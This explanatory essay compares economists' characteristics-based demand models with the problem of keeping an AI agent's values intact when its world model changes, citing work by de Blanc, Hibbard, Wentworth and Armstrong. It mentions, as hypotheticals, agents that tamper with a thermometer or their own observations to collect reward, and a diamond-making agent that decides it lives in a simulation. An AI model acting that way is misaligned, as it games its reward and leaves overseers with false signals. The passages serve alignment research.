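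This doesn't affect new products that keep the old link between size and weight, such as a 15-inch laptop that weighs 1.75 kilograms. All three rows give that laptop the same value. Characteristics are less tightly linked in real markets, but the links can still make estimates unreliable, as happened with speed and memory in Pakes's computer data. When two characteristics are linked in its training examples, an AI system can likewise learn the wrong one.

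### Measured and perceived characteristics

A list can also contain accurate measurements of the wrong things. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2022) compare a 2020 Toyota Camry with a 2020 Mini Clubman. The two cars are similar in power, fuel economy and passenger space, and their weights differ by only 6 pounds. Yet the economists doubt that buyers would consider them close alternatives.

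Buyers' perceptions can even change which design looks best. For *Incorporating Subjective Characteristics in Product Design and Evaluations*, Luo, Kannan and Ratchford (2008) worked with an American manufacturer on a handheld power tool. Its shape, switch, weight and price could be combined in 72 ways, and the researchers had realistic prototypes made of ten of them. Fifty-one construction and metal workers handled all ten and rated how likely they were to buy each one, then said how powerful and comfortable each tool seemed.

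A standard model relates the ratings directly to the measured characteristics. Luo and colleagues added a second route, in which a switch affects how comfortable the tool seems, and comfort then affects the intention to buy. They also allowed for differences between people, since a worker with small hands may find every version uncomfortable. The table shows how many points two of the four switches added to the intention to buy:

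| | Trigger | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.180 | 0.234 |
| Model with perceptions: direct effect | −0.015 | 0.065 |
| Effect through perceived power | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Effect through perceived comfort | 0.331 | 0.094 |
| Total with perceptions | 0.332 | 0.162 |

The standard model favours the paddle, while the model with perceptions favours the trigger, almost entirely because the trigger felt more comfortable. There were no sales to show which model was right. When Luo and colleagues predicted the ratings of each prototype from those of the other nine, the average error was 11.5 percentage points with perceptions and 13.4 without. This supports the model with perceptions in general, but it does not directly test the comparison between the two switches.

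The results for price are harder to interpret. In the standard model, workers seemed to prefer the tool at $129, the highest price. Luo and colleagues explain that the workers disliked paying more, but that an expensive tool seemed more powerful to them. Their average estimates only partly support this. At $129, the appearance of power adds about 0.025 points, but the direct effect of the price subtracts 0.087. Because tastes varied widely, the explanation may still hold for some workers.

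With these estimates, the manufacturer could predict how comfortable people would find an untested combination of these shapes and switches. It would have to build a fifth kind of switch and have people try it before it could predict the comfort of designs that used it.

### A characteristic with no history

Suppose an economist estimates a demand model from sales of desktop computers, before anyone has sold a laptop. The model's list of characteristics includes weight, but buyers put almost no value on it because a desktop stays where it is. The first laptop is 12 kilograms lighter. Its smaller screen lowers its value by $200 and its slower chip by $300, so the model predicts that buyers will value it at $500 less than a desktop. But a buyer who would pay $800 to work on trains values it at $300 more than a desktop.

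In Train's terms, weight has become a non-generic characteristic, because people value it differently in the new product. Adding "portability" to the list would not have helped, because every desktop would have scored zero on it, just as goods A and B scored zero on good C's third characteristic.

Ackerberg and colleagues give the laptop and the Mazda Miata, a small sports car, as examples of launches that such models would predict poorly. A longer list of characteristics also makes a model more complex. They calculate that with five characteristics and normally distributed tastes, a model needs 20 numbers to describe how tastes vary. By the same formula, a model with ten characteristics needs 65.

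Unobserved quality is a poor substitute for the missing characteristic, even after the launch. It adds the same amount to the laptop's value for everyone, but portability is worth a lot to a traveller and nothing to someone who never leaves the office. A model that relies on unobserved quality could therefore match the laptop's total sales and still be wrong about who buys it. Ackerberg and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, but report that researchers who tried letting people value unobserved quality differently had found no need to.

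Athey and Imbens (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models with Multiple Unobserved Choice Characteristics*, proved that if people maximise utility and always want more of each unobserved characteristic, two such characteristics are enough to explain any pattern of choices, however many products there are, though one may not be. Other researchers maintain that a few characteristics can never capture how products differ. The proof counters this claim only for choices people have already made, and only if the utility function can take any form. A forecaster still would not know what the two characteristics were, or how much of each a new product had.

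### Learning characteristics from comparisons

Researchers can try to learn the characteristics from data instead of drawing up a list. Magnolfi and colleagues asked 456 students and 220 online workers which breakfast cereals were alike. Each question showed one cereal and eight others, and the respondent picked the two most similar to the first. Each answer ranks both of those cereals as closer to the first than each of the other six, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 comparisons. The survey produced 107,820 comparisons.

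A computer then places the cereals on a map so that similar ones are close together. For any map, the method gives a probability that a person will judge cereal A to be closer to B than to C:

probability = K(distance from A to B) ÷ [K(distance from A to B) + K(distance from A to C)]

K(d) = (1 + d² ÷ α) to the power −(α + 1) ÷ 2

The number α is a setting of the method. If α is 1, B is one unit from A, and C is two units from A, then K is 1/2 for B and 1/5 for C, and the probability is 71 percent. The computer adjusts the cereals' positions on the map to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. With 86 cereals and a map of six dimensions, it must find 516 coordinates. Those coordinates can replace fat and sugar as the characteristics in a demand model.

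The map matched common sense better than the nutrition label did. By sugar, fibre and calories from fat, Cocoa Pebbles are closer to a fruit-flavoured cereal than to Cocoa Krispies, but the survey grouped the two cocoa cereals together. In a demand model based on the map, a 1 percent rise in the price of one cocoa cereal raised sales of the other by 0.106 percent, compared with 0.069 percent in a model based mainly on nutrition. In the nutrition model, Honey Nut Cheerios also competed more closely with Cocoa Pebbles than with another honey cereal.

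These estimates are more plausible, but Magnolfi and colleagues had no record of what shoppers did when their usual cereal was missing. The map barely helped explain sales. A model using the map accounted for 83.8 percent of the variation, compared with 83.7 percent for one using nutrition and 83.4 percent for one that ignored similarity. As a check, they made a second map based on which cereals the same households bought. The two maps' estimates of how sales respond to rivals' prices had a correlation of 0.51, which is only moderate agreement.

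### Learning characteristics from text and images

Surveys of this kind are costly, and most products already come with a description and a photograph. Bajari and colleagues used descriptions and photographs to impute clothing prices. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) uses them to predict what people will choose when the product they want is unavailable.

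As in the clothing study, a neural network turns each description or photograph into a list of numbers. Compiani and colleagues use pretrained networks, which give similar inputs similar lists. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which the products in a category differ most. A product's position along each direction becomes one characteristic in a logit model with random coefficients. The researchers add random coefficients only while the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity.

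To test the predictions, Compiani and colleagues asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books as if they were in a shop. They then removed the chosen book and asked for a second choice from the other nine. Prices and the order of the books varied at random between participants. The researchers estimated each model from the first choices alone and compared its predictions with the second choices:

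| Source of the characteristics | Reduction in error compared with an ordinary logit model |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Listed genre, year and length | 11.7% |
| Plot descriptions | 17% |
| Customer reviews | 23% |

Reviews did about twice as well as the listed characteristics, and adding the list to the reviews brought no improvement. However, the list was short, and the selection procedure kept only year and length. A better list might have narrowed the gap.

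Of the people who first chose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*, 35 percent took another self-help book, *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, as their second choice. The ordinary logit model predicted 14 percent, the model using the list of characteristics 22 percent, and the model using reviews 27 percent. For one fantasy novel, the most common second choice was another book in the same series, which 28 percent chose. The model using reviews predicted only 10 percent, even though the reviews placed the two books close together. The prediction also depends on how much people care about what the books have in common, and Compiani and colleagues suspect that the first choices varied too little to show how strongly tastes differed.

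The best kind of data also varies by category. Across 40 categories of Amazon purchases, product titles worked best for underwear, reviews for shirts and images for Xbox games. Learned characteristics improved the fit in all 40, but without data on second choices, nobody could check whether they also improved predictions.

Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, found that a model gives poor coordinates almost no weight. This limits the damage they do, but the model falls back towards the ordinary logit model, with its red bus problem. Their correction uses the remaining gaps between the model's predictions and the observed choices. On the data from the book experiment, it raised the share of correctly identified closest substitutes from 40 to 70 percent.

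### Can learned characteristics describe a product nobody has bought?

Launching an unfamiliar product differs from the book experiment, which removed a familiar one. Compiani and colleagues note that researchers have to construct a hypothetical product's coordinates from marketing material or early shop listings. This rules out customer reviews, which predicted best. Their model also had a constant for each book, which a new book would lack, just as a newly built school in Boston would have lacked one. Christensen and Compiani's correction has a similar limit, since there are no observed choices of the new product to compare with the model's predictions.

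Characteristics learned from behaviour are even less use before a launch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, learned the characteristics of films and series from what people watched, so a new title had none. For new titles, the study had to use characteristics from outside the viewing data. This version was also more accurate until the researchers had data on about 30 percent of users. McClure (2025), in *Using Default Recommendations in Demand Estimation*, places hotels on a map using the alternatives that Google Travel recommends for each one. A hotel that has not opened would have no place on it.

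Written descriptions avoid this difficulty, and newer work tries to extract more information from them. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) is about the lowest bid a seller should accept in an auction. Compiani and colleagues use an existing neural network without retraining it, whereas the auction study retrains a language model on past bids so that it learns which parts of a description matter to bidders. The study calculates its margins of error as if the learned characteristics were correct, so the margins may be too narrow for an unusual item, as Pathak and Shi's were for school choices.

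All these methods infer tastes from people's choices among existing products, so they help to reveal preferences people already have, with little risk of creating new ones. Magnolfi and colleagues asked survey respondents which cereals were alike, not which ones they wanted. But the methods can only find differences between products in the data. Descriptions of desktop computers would not have produced a coordinate for whether a computer can be used on a train. And as Compiani and colleagues point out, the coordinates are only correlated with what people want. Putting a mystery-style cover on a self-help book would change the book's coordinates without making it a better read for mystery fans.

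### Asking people about products they cannot buy yet

A firm can also ask people about the new product directly. In conjoint analysis, researchers show people several versions of a product, and infer the value of each characteristic from their ratings or choices. Suppose a survey includes laptops that no shop sells, all at the same price, and people give them these average ratings out of ten:

| | 1 kilogram | 2 kilograms |
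|---|---|---|
| 12-inch screen | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 16-inch screen | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Four more inches of screen raise a laptop's rating by 2 points, and an extra kilogram lowers it by 1.2. If a $100 price rise lowers the rating by 1 point, an inch is worth $50 and a kilogram −$120. These values match the middle row of the first table. No amount of sales data could have singled out that row, but the survey can because it varies size and weight independently.

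The number of possible versions grows quickly as characteristics are added, so researchers usually test only a selection. Luo and colleagues tested ten of 72 possible power tools, which let them estimate the separate effect of each characteristic. Their simulations showed that they could not have detected an interaction, such as a switch that is comfortable only on a light tool. The car's speed and flexibility might have interacted in this way, making the combination worth more than the two characteristics valued separately.

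Luo and colleagues checked their method against real purchases in a second study, on toothbrushes. One group of 84 students handled 14 toothbrushes and rated how likely they were to buy each one. Another group of 64 saw pictures and descriptions instead. Every student also received $5 to buy one of five other toothbrushes, and kept the change.

| How the researchers predicted the purchase | Correct predictions |
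|---|---|
| Students handled the toothbrushes, model includes perceptions | 75% (63 of 84) |
| Students handled the toothbrushes, standard model | 65% (55 of 84) |
| Students saw pictures and descriptions, standard model | 61% (39 of 64) |

A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time, so even the answers about pictures contained a good deal of information. The groups were small, so the difference between 65 and 61 percent could easily be due to chance.

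Predicting which toothbrush people will buy is easier than estimating how much they would pay for a feature. Dividing the effect of the bristles by the effect of price gives a rough value for replacing plain bristles with the "two circulars" design. This value is between $5 and $6 for the students who handled the toothbrushes and about $14 for those who saw pictures, who reacted only about a third as strongly to price. None of the rated toothbrushes cost more than $4.59, and the students had $5 to spend. The picture group's answers predicted most purchases correctly, but a firm that based its price on the $14 figure would probably sell very little.

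Contingent valuation is a more direct method that asks people how much they would pay. *Estimating Demand for a New Product* (Sun, 2026) shows how to turn the answers into a demand curve. If everyone buys at most one unit, demand at a given price is the number of people in the market multiplied by the share who say they would pay more than that. Suppose five people would pay $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for a new coffee. At $3.50, three of the five would buy it, so a town of 1,000 similar people would buy 600 cups.

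The result is only as accurate as the stated amounts, and people who answer a hypothetical question don't have to pay what they say they would. Sun's method can tolerate small errors under some assumptions. One way to encourage truthful answers is a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the product at $12 gains nothing by bidding $15 or $9, because the bid affects only whether they win, not what they pay. But the seller must have a product to sell, and a firm at the planning stage usually doesn't.

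### Do the questions change the answers?

Different ways of asking about a preference often give different answers, which shouldn't happen if people already have that preference. Sun warns that answers tend to follow any amount the interviewer mentions first, and recommends choosing that amount at random. Suppose people who first hear $200 say they would pay $300 on average for a new laptop, and people who first hear $600 say $450. Random opening amounts would expose the problem, but the overall average of $375 would still depend on which amounts the researcher had chosen.

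Questions about characteristics can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues asked the workers about comfort and power only after they had rated every power tool, because earlier research had found that such questions could significantly alter preferences. A worker who has just been asked about comfort may give it more weight than he would in a shop.

People can also give different answers because they disagree about what a product will do, even when they want the same things from it. The students who handled the toothbrushes liked the "two circulars" bristles best, while those who saw pictures preferred a three-layered design. Both groups may have wanted comfort and clean teeth, for example, but disagreed about which bristles would provide them. In Lancaster's terms, they would have had the same preferences over characteristics but different beliefs about the consumption technology. Better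 information would then reveal what they already wanted. Different beliefs can't so easily explain why the two groups reacted differently to price, since $4.59 means the same on a tag as on a screen. But the groups consisted of different people, so chance may account for part of the difference.

When a characteristic is wholly new, it is less clear that people already have a preference to reveal. Someone who has only used a desktop computer may never have wondered what being able to work on a train would be worth to them. People will probably name a higher figure if the question mentions long journeys than if it mentions carrying the machine home every evening. The firm could lend people a prototype for a month before asking. Their answers would probably be a better guide to what experienced users will pay, but the month would have helped to form the preferences they reported.

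## Would values defined over characteristics survive a change in an AI's world model?

An agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature faces a harder version of the economist's problem of valuing a new good. A product launch adds one good to a list that otherwise stays the same. But when the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain none of the states it used to score.

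Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. For example, they could reward the agent whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want a warm room, and the reading is only a proxy for that. The agent might learn to tamper with the thermometer. De Blanc therefore defines the goal in terms of the world and looks for a systematic way to translate it into a new model.

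### De Blanc's corridor

The procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and observations.

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

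The translation uses a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map can give probabilities, so a new cell may correspond partly to one old cell and partly to another. A new state, s, then gets the expected utility of the old states that correspond to it:

new utility of s = U(φ(s))

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones. Together, the two maps should let each model simulate the other. Suppose the agent is in the fourth of the five cells and is predicting the result of stepping right. It translates its position into the old model, takes the step there and translates the result back. The answer should match the new model's prediction. The reverse simulation should work too, and the translated states should lead to the same observations. A computer searches for the two maps with the smallest total error, using a standard measure of the difference between probability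 distributions.

The best result from ten runs was:

| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding cell in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the right end, as most people would expect. The translation is much less accurate in the middle. A step right from the third cell always leads to the fourth, but de Blanc's maps give the fourth a probability of only 36 percent and give the fifth about 50 percent. This error does not affect the agent's goal, which concerns only an end cell.

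Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map gives the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent would stand next to the right end. That is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the old corridor, both descriptions referred to the same cell. De Blanc's criterion compares only the models' predictions, and these contain no information about which description the programmers meant.

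De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in this small example, the search sometimes stopped at maps that were not the best available, and those maps might have translated the goal differently.

### Goals that refer to a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) starts from the problem of tampering. An agent whose utility depends only on its observations may alter those observations, if it can, instead of changing the world. Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model.

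Programmers cannot name the parts of a model before the agent has learned it. They can instead write a specification using descriptions, images or other data, and the agent looks for a matching structure in its model. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health.

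Hibbard gives a very simple example in which an environment has three on-off variables and the agent can observe two of them. The agent's goal is to set a switch to match the variable it cannot observe. The observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps, which two on-off variables cannot produce by themselves, so the agent infers that a third exists. This hidden variable fits the description in its goal. The agent could overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because it would then gradually lose track of the hidden variable and set the switch correctly less often.

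If the agent later learns a better model, it can search again for a match to the same specification. Hibbard acknowledges that the match may change, and that a specification may match nothing or more than one thing. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding one. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching method exists, and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. "Health" is much harder to match than the simple case, in which the agent had only one hidden variable to find.

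### The parallel with consumer theory

An agent's values can have the same form as the derived utility function in Lancaster's model, u(x) = U(Bx). If s is a state of its world model, c is a map from states to characteristics, and V is a value function over characteristics, then

v(s) = V(c(s))

| | Consumer | Artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person or agent chooses between | Bundles of goods, x | Actions that lead to states of the world, s |
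| What supplies the characteristics | Consumption technology, B | Map from states to characteristics, c |
| What stays the same | Utility over characteristics, U | Value function over characteristics, V |
| What is new | A good, which adds a column to B | States, for which c needs new values |

De Blanc's formula, U(φ(s)), also has this form, with the old states in place of characteristics. Characteristics make the translation easier because the agent does not have to recover the entire old state. If the corridor agent's goal had been to be one step from the right end, the agent could have counted steps in either corridor without matching any cells.

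Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses nearly the same mathematics to study how AI systems can learn from human feedback. In its model, a person's ontology maps a sequence of events to the amount of each characteristic it contains. The person gives each characteristic a weight, and the value of the sequence is the weighted sum of those amounts. This is Lancaster's model with a linear utility function.

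Lang and Forré also distinguish the characteristics that are present from those a person believes are present. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it positive feedback. A researcher who knew about this mistake could still learn from the feedback that these people valued grasping. The consumer who underestimated good C made the same kind of mistake.

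Their work includes a condition for moving values from one list of characteristics to another. Roughly, an AI's list can represent a person's values if each characteristic the person cares about is a weighted sum of characteristics on the AI's list. Suppose a person values fat in milk, and an AI's model records saturated and unsaturated fat separately. Total fat is the sum of the two, so the AI can give each the weight the person gives to fat. But somebody has to know that the two add up to what the person means by fat.

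### New objects, finer descriptions and broken concepts

How well the parallel works depends on what has changed in the agent's model. The simplest change is a new object with old characteristics. *Ontology identification*, an article on the website LessWrong, describes a hypothetical agent that must produce as much diamond as possible. The agent's programmers define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the agent discovers a new way to make diamonds, it can count the atoms in them as before. Like good C, the discovery adds a column to the table but leaves the rows unchanged.

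A finer description of an old characteristic requires more work. Suppose the programmers knew about atoms but not about their parts, and the agent discovers that atoms have nuclei. Common sense suggests that it should now treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and a bond as a sharing of electrons. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. Heat turns out to be the disordered motion of particles, so somebody who valued warmth can still value it under the new description. The agent keeps its value function but needs a new formula for calculating warmth from the states of its model.

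Whether such a formula preserves everything depends on how well the two models agree. In the AXRP podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed a container of gas. The old model links pressure, volume and temperature by the ideal gas law, and the new one describes atoms bouncing around. If the law follows exactly from the atoms' average behaviour, the agent has only refined its description. But with different types of atoms, the law may be only approximately true, in which case the agent has also found an error in its old model. If it used to calculate temperature from pressure and volume, the result may now differ from the temperature based on the atoms' motion, and the agent has to choose between them.

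A characteristic can also split. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that almost all human concepts refer to collections of correlated properties, and that a label stops working well when the correlations break down. One of their examples is death, which people used to define as the heart stopping:

| Person | Has the heart stopped? | Has the brain died? | Dead by the heart definition? | Dead by the brain definition? |
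|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | No | No | No | No |
| Body in a morgue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient during a heart transplant | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree on the first two people but not on the patient. As Franklin and colleagues point out, a police AI trained on the older definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Records from before such surgery could not show which definition to use, just as sales of old laptops could not separate the value of a larger screen from that of extra weight. The diamond agent has a similar problem with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The programmers never decided whether it counts, because they did not know about neutrons.

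Finally, a characteristic may turn out to refer to nothing. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. An agent that valued only caloric would give every possible future the same score and have no reason to prefer any action.

The LessWrong article describes a stranger possibility, in which the diamond agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, it concludes that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating that physics and controlling what its camera shows. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. An agent that could understand quantum physics, but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, would behave the same way.

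### Does the problem return one level down?

Lancaster could treat the consumption technology as objective because the launch of a new yoghurt does not change the laboratory test for fat. When an agent's world model changes, the definition of what it is measuring may change too. This leads to the main objection to the parallel:

1. The agent's value function takes amounts of characteristics as its input, so the agent can score a state only if it knows those amounts.
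2. The agent gets the amounts from a map, which its programmers defined for the states of the old model.
3. The new model describes the world in different states, to which the old map does not apply.
4. The agent therefore needs a new map. Many possible maps would agree with the old one about every situation the agent has met, but disagree about others.
5. The value function cannot choose between these maps, because it can only score the amounts that a map supplies.

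If all five premises hold, the agent's preferences over new states remain undefined until something else determines the map, because the map, like the agent's original value function, does not cover those states.

The third premise is less convincing if programmers define a characteristic by a measurement. A definition such as "whatever this thermometer reads" still makes sense after any change in physics, provided the agent still has the thermometer, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper with the instrument. Definitions that refer to the world avoid that incentive, but the agent may have to reinterpret them when its world model changes.

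The fourth premise is true of every change in ontology but matters more for some than others. An agent can describe its past observations in terms of the new model and look for a formula that gives the old amounts. For the temperature of a gas, there is an obvious candidate in physics. For death, the heart and brain definitions both fit all the old cases, so more cases of the same kind would not help the agent choose between them.

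Choosing between such definitions can also require a moral judgement. The LessWrong article considers an agent that values people and then learns to describe minds by their parts and abilities. Chimpanzees share some of these parts with humans but lack others. A new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions would settle how much chimpanzees matter, even if its author saw it as a technical change.

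Defining values over characteristics can still make the problem smaller. The corridor agent needed to find only the right end, and an agent that cares about a few characteristics does not need to translate the rest of its old model. Economists also benefit because new characteristics seem to appear much less often than new goods. An agent may not have this advantage, since a single change in its model could affect every characteristic it values.

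According to the LessWrong article, an agent is likely to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physical laws. A definition tied to the old representation could then stop working even though the agent's beliefs about diamonds had hardly changed.

### Are some characteristics recoverable from any good model?

Temperature survived the change from classical to quantum physics, and there may be a general reason why some concepts survive such changes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas. Each agent uses unobserved variables, called latents, to explain the connection between the two parts. For the gas, Alice might use temperature, and Bob the positions and speeds of all the molecules.

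Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, learning about one region gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either region alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Each region gives nearly the same estimate of it, and apart from their shared temperature, the detailed movements of molecules in distant regions are almost unrelated.

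Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob can calculate it from any latent that fully explains the connection between the regions. Bob's latent must contain all the information the regions share, which includes Alice's latent because it can be worked out from either region alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use a complete description of either region as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from each region alone.

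The results also hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch will usually do so in the second. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

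If Alice stands for an agent's old model and Bob for its new one, the theorem guarantees that a map from the new model to the old characteristic exists. This would answer the objection for any characteristic that meets the conditions. But the theorem does not show how to find the map. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

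The theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions about the two regions, but agents often replace a model because its predictions were wrong. The models can disagree about other things, so the concept of temperature could survive a revolution in a distant branch of physics. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same idea, warns that arguably small differences in predictions can sometimes cause large failures, but adds that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment.

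Natural latents do not always exist, and no one has shown that the things people value are natural latents. Either the heart or the brain was once enough to tell whether a person had died, so death was roughly redundant across the two. Transplant surgery ended that redundancy, so the theorem no longer guarantees a translation for a patient undergoing a transplant.

### Can an agent extend a concept that has split?

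Armstrong's approach to such cases, concept extrapolation, is meant to extend a concept from the situations where people defined it to new ones while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When properties that used to occur together no longer do, the agent lists several goals that would fit its original instructions.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes an AI whose reward is based on pictures of people. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". The AI then becomes able to change the words. Its instructions could have referred to the faces or to the words, so it should now consider both goals.

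New observations can help the agent decide which candidates to list. Armstrong gives the example of images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. A person sees two properties, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use any curve of either digit to tell the images apart. If the agent later sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns, even without labels, that the top and bottom digits can differ.

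Armstrong suggests that the agent then combine the remaining candidate goals cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. This ranks options in the same order as multiplying the scores, as the formula z₁ × z₂ did in the example of goods A, B and C. An option that scores 40 on both goals beats one that scores 100 on one goal and 1 on the other, because 40 × 40 is greater than 100 × 1.

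A cautious combination does not work if the candidates are direct opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a person who seems to want a high bank balance, but might want a low one after some unrelated event. Before the event, the evidence fits both a lasting desire for a high balance and one that will reverse. Afterwards, no balance can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. That seems sensible, but it requires judging which events are relevant, and Armstrong agreed that people use human judgement to do this.

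Armstrong acknowledges that no theory shows the approach must succeed or must fail, and he regards the question as mainly experimental. He also concedes that judging whether someone has extended a concept well depends on values, which themselves have to be extended to the new situation. The approach therefore still needs a way to choose among candidate extensions, or combine them, without assuming the answer. Researchers can test parts of the approach on trained systems, where they know which goal they intended.

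### Can an agent reinterpret its old terms?

In an article on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that if something a person values turns out to consist of something else, the person should by default value it under the new description as they did under the old one. He calls this rescuing the utility function. For example, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is.

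The rule does not follow from logic alone. Yudkowsky compares an agent that has stopped caring about warmth with one that now values the motion of particles. Both agents are consistent, and neither would want to become the other. The argument for the rule relies on the intuition of people who have not yet decided, most of whom would find it strange to stop valuing something because it has parts. An artificial agent might not share this intuition, so its designers would have to build the rule in.

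The rule would also have to be made precise, but the LessWrong article describes how to do this as an open problem and offers no candidate formula. This is harder when a concept splits in two. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and fireplaces as one thing, the default would be to value both spiciness and the motion of particles. But Yudkowsky allows that learning they are different might reasonably change how people feel about one of them.

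Yudkowsky distinguishes a feeling from a theory about it when a term turns out to refer to nothing. Suppose someone enjoyed warmth, came to believe that warmth was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was what mattered. After learning that caloric does not exist, this person could stop caring about warmth or look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to return to the original enjoyment of warmth and connect it to the correct account of heat.

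It is less clear how far back to go when a theory did not depend on a factual error. Yudkowsky's example is a woman who believes in private property and then learns that objects are made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could apply her theory to atoms with a few adjustments, or start again from her earlier feelings about ownership and reward. Yudkowsky leaves open which kinds of theory an AI should preserve when it works out what someone wants.

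If an artificial agent's programmers told it only to produce caloric, it has no earlier feeling about warmth to go back to, and it would need some record of why they wanted caloric. It could ask them, but the LessWrong article points out that it would first have to find them in its new model. If its old model defined programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, it would have the same difficulty finding them as it had finding diamonds.

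## How do AI reward models built from characteristics behave in new situations?

Engineers already train AI systems with rewards of the form v(s) = V(c(s)), usually with V as a weighted sum. Researchers have measured how well these values carry over to new situations, but so far they have mostly tested new inputs rather than a new model of the world.

### From hand-chosen lists to learned scores

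In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Researchers used to choose by hand the characteristics that the reward depends on. In 2004, for example, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had a program copy driving styles in a simulator. They listed characteristics such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, and the program looked for weights that would explain the driving. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of mushroom picking, where the reward is a weighted sum of a mushroom's colour, shape and weight. Someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape also suggests that its weight doesn't matter, which the choice alone would not reveal.

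It is much harder to list everything that makes a written answer good. Developers of language models therefore usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs as people would judge them. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, then

probability that people prefer answer 1 = exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

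AI researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit formula with two options. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the score should ideally equal a weighted sum of the answer's qualities, using the weights people actually give them. But if the better answers in the data also tend to be more detailed or polite, the model may learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

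Separate ratings can reduce this confusion. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected about 37,000 answers, each rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They wanted to avoid training models to prefer an unhelpful answer just because it was long.

### How one reward model combines 19 scores

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It starts from a single-score reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. The reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. A linear regression then finds the weights on those numbers that best predict the ratings in eight datasets.

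Ratings contain more information than comparisons. If one answer scores 1 and another 5, a comparison records only that the second was better, just as it would for scores of 2 and 3.

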